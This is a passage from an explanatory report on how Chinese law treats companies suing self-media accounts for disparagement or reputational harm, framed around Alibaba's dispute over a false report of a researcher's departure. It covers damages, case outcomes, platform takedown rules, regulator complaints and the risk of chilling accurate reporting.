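The Anti-Unfair Competition Law is less generous as written. Article 22 also bases compensation on the victim's loss or the wrongdoer's profit, and adds the reasonable cost of stopping the wrongdoing. When neither figure can be determined, it lets courts award up to 5 million yuan for passing off one's goods as another's or misusing trade secrets, but not for disparagement. Courts have still awarded round sums in disparagement cases to cover losses and costs together.

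Audience size alone does not determine the award. Duan's video about the underwear had about 12.2 million plays, and the court awarded Pangdonglai 400,000 yuan. In a case brought by the phone maker vivo, the videos had only several hundred thousand plays in total, but the award was 1.3 million yuan. An agency had organised those videos and profited from them, which probably explains much of the difference.

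Alibaba may care more about an apology than about money. Courts can order a defendant to stop, correct the record and apologise, and under Article 1000 these remedies must be proportionate to what the defendant did and how far the effects spread. If the defendant refuses, the court can publish the judgment at the defendant's expense. For one article that Alibaba denied the same day, a short published correction would be more likely than a large payment.

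### What courts have decided in similar cases

Chinese companies have won many recent cases against self-media accounts. The table gives five.

| Claimant and defendant | Claim | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangdonglai v. the blogger Duan | Reputation | 400,000 yuan and an apology video | Just under four months from video to judgment |
| A carmaker v. 电车小飞 | Disparagement | 100,000 yuan and 30 days of public apology | About 21 months from the last post to the appeal judgment |
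| Xiaomi v. AutoReport | Reputation | 5 million yuan and an apology, at first instance | Ruling reported in February 2026 |
| vivo v. the agency Qianpai and its bloggers | Disparagement | 1.3 million yuan, at first instance | Ruling reported in September 2026 |
| A shuttlecock maker v. a blogger | Disparagement | 250,000 yuan and a corrective statement | About seven months at most from lawsuit to judgment |

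The Pangdonglai case was unusually fast. Duan posted the video on 4 February 2025, and the court announced its decision at the end of the hearing on 28 May, according to Huanqiu's *胖东来与“红内裤”事件博主名誉纠纷案宣判* (2025). Duan had to read out a court-approved apology on video and keep that video online for 30 days. Duan had deleted the original video before the trial, so prompt deletion would not necessarily protect the account that wrote about Zhou Hao.

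Xiaomi's award is much larger than the others. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the account, run by the advertising company Beijing Yiche Interactive, had spread false and disparaging content about Xiaomi. A business with a corporate parent may be able to pay a sum that would ruin an individual. The outlet also reported an award of 300,000 yuan against another account for exaggerated and defamatory claims about a luxury car, the Zunjie S800.

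The vivo case reveals the most about how some accounts operate. Legal Daily's *新品屡遭“测评诋毁” 法规剑指幕后推手* (2026) described 32 sets of videos, released around product launches, in which bloggers called vivo's phones the worst and most expensive ever and falsely said they were not waterproof. The videos carried advertisements for a second-hand phone platform. 凤凰网's *vivo回应遭MCN集中贬损* (2026) added that the agency, Qianpai, approved the videos before publication and handled the advertising orders. One blogger said he received only about 6% of the income. The court held Qianpai fully liable and the bloggers jointly liable for the videos they took part in. Both sides have appealed, according to DoNews' *MCN公司组织博主诋毁vivo被判赔130万元*.

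Qianpai lost another case in November 2026, and this judgment is final. IT Home reported that the Anhui High Court had upheld a judgment in favor of Visionox, a maker of display screens, over a long series of disparaging videos. Qianpai has since complied with the judgment, which included an apology and compensation.

Unlike Alibaba's case, nearly all of these cases involved attacks on products, often repeated and insulting, and it is easy to see how a buyer might react to them. None of the five cases in the table concerned a false report that an employee had left. They suggest that a Chinese court would take Alibaba's complaint seriously, but give little guidance on whether such a report damages a company at all.

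All five companies won, at least at first instance. These wins are a poor guide to a claimant's chances, because companies publicise their victories and keep quiet about defeats, and the Supreme People's Court selects model cases partly to signal its priorities. *Top court steps up protection of firms' reputation rights* (Cao, 2025) reported that the court had told judges nationwide to severely punish malicious online falsehoods about companies. There is no known judgment from 2024 to 2026 in a case that Alibaba brought against a self-media account.

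### Quicker routes than a lawsuit

Alibaba could ask the platform that hosts the article to remove it. Under Article 1194, both users and platforms are liable for wrongs they commit online. Under Article 1195, Alibaba would have to send the platform preliminary evidence and proof of identity. The platform would then have to forward the complaint to the user and take whatever measures the evidence justifies, such as deleting or blocking the article. If it acted too slowly, it would share liability for the additional harm. Under Article 1197, a platform is also liable if it knew or should have known about the wrong and did nothing, even without a complaint.

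Article 1196 lets the user object by sending the platform a declaration, with preliminary evidence, that they have done nothing wrong. The platform forwards this to the complainant and tells them to go to the authorities or to court. If the complainant does neither within a reasonable time, the platform must lift its measures. Long Jun, a law professor interviewed in CGTN's *China's Civil Code* (2020), said this makes the platform a messenger rather than the final judge. A complainant who causes damage with a mistaken notice must also pay for it, which gives companies some reason not to demand the removal of true stories.

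A court can also order someone to stop before the trial ends. Under Article 997, the applicant must provide evidence of a current or imminent violation and show that delay would cause irreparable harm. Xiaomi obtained such an order in 2021, and the Supreme People's Court (2023) later cited the immediate deletion of the article and video as a model. Alibaba would find it harder to show irreparable harm after its denial had reached most of the business press.

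Anyone can complain without going to court through the 12377 reporting service of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The service passes the case to a local office or straight to the website. According to the Chambers guide, this usually leads to the content being deleted, and in serious cases the regulator can have the account suspended or closed.

The regulator also runs campaigns against particular kinds of content, called "Clear and Bright" (清朗, *Qinglang*). During one against rumours in late 2022, major platforms closed more than 5,400 accounts. Internet Info Agency reported two further campaigns in 2025, after some car accounts used reviews as cover for organised attacks on manufacturers. During such a campaign, a complaint from a company of Alibaba's size could get an account removed long before a court decided whether its story was false.

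Since 1 September 2026, new rules have put more pressure on MCNs, the agencies that manage accounts. Under Article 28 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the market regulator can also fine a business between 100,000 and 1 million yuan for disparagement, or up to 5 million in serious cases. The old upper limits were 500,000 and 3 million.

Police sometimes intervene as well. Huanqiu's *真相来了丨一句不实言论让茶饮企业深陷舆论风暴* (2026) reported that Shanghai police took up a case after a blogger likened a well-known brand's highly caffeinated tea drinks to "quasi-drugs" in December 2025. Under China's public order law, police can detain someone for five to ten days for defaming another person with invented facts. Defamation can become a crime once 5,000 people have viewed a false post or 500 have forwarded it. Nobody has reported that police are looking into the article about Zhou Hao, and a mistaken story about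 a job change would be a weak basis for criminal charges.

### Would such lawsuits keep true departures out of the news?

News of a real departure often comes first from anonymous sources. If publishers fear a lawsuit whenever such a source is wrong, they will drop some accurate stories.

Chinese law gives a publisher few ways to end a weak case early. Some countries have rules against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), in which a powerful claimant sues mainly to silence a critic. The Chambers guide says that the concept does not exist in Chinese law, that courts readily accept defamation cases, and that a case can be worth bringing for the apology even if the damages are modest. Alibaba can easily afford such a case, while an individual who runs an account might delete a true story to avoid one.

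Some companies sue over well-supported statements. Huanqiu's *试用期被辞退,网络“吐槽”侵犯公司名誉权?* described a company in Guangxi that dismissed a salesman during his probation. After an arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful, he posted videos showing the dismissal notice and the ruling under the tag "illegal dismissal". The company sued him for 10,000 yuan, a public apology and the removal of the videos. A defendant in his position has to spend time and money defending himself even if he wins.

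However, Articles 1025 and 1026 protect a publisher that made reasonable checks, even if its story turns out to be false. Cautious wording, like that of the DoNews report on Bai Shuai, is easy to use and would help to show care. The publisher can also ask the company for comment, print the reply and keep a record of its sources. If the story is true and free of insults, the publisher has a defence even without those checks.

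False reports of a resignation can also harm people. The researcher may have to reassure colleagues and customers, and the team may lose recruits who believe it is collapsing. A publisher who invents a departure to attract readers adds nothing to the public's knowledge of the company, so there is little reason to protect that publisher.

The reply is weaker outside court, because most disputes over online stories probably never reach a judge who could weigh the six factors in Article 1026. An operator threatened by a large company may delete the article the same day, and a platform may remove it rather than investigate. The protection for careful reporting also depends on proof, which is hardest to provide when the only witness is an employee who would lose his job for talking.

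Alibaba could reduce the risk to honest reporting by suing only over the article it has identified and publishing its evidence that the story was false. Because its warning is broader than that, a writer with a true but unconfirmed tip cannot know whether the company would treat it as a rumour.
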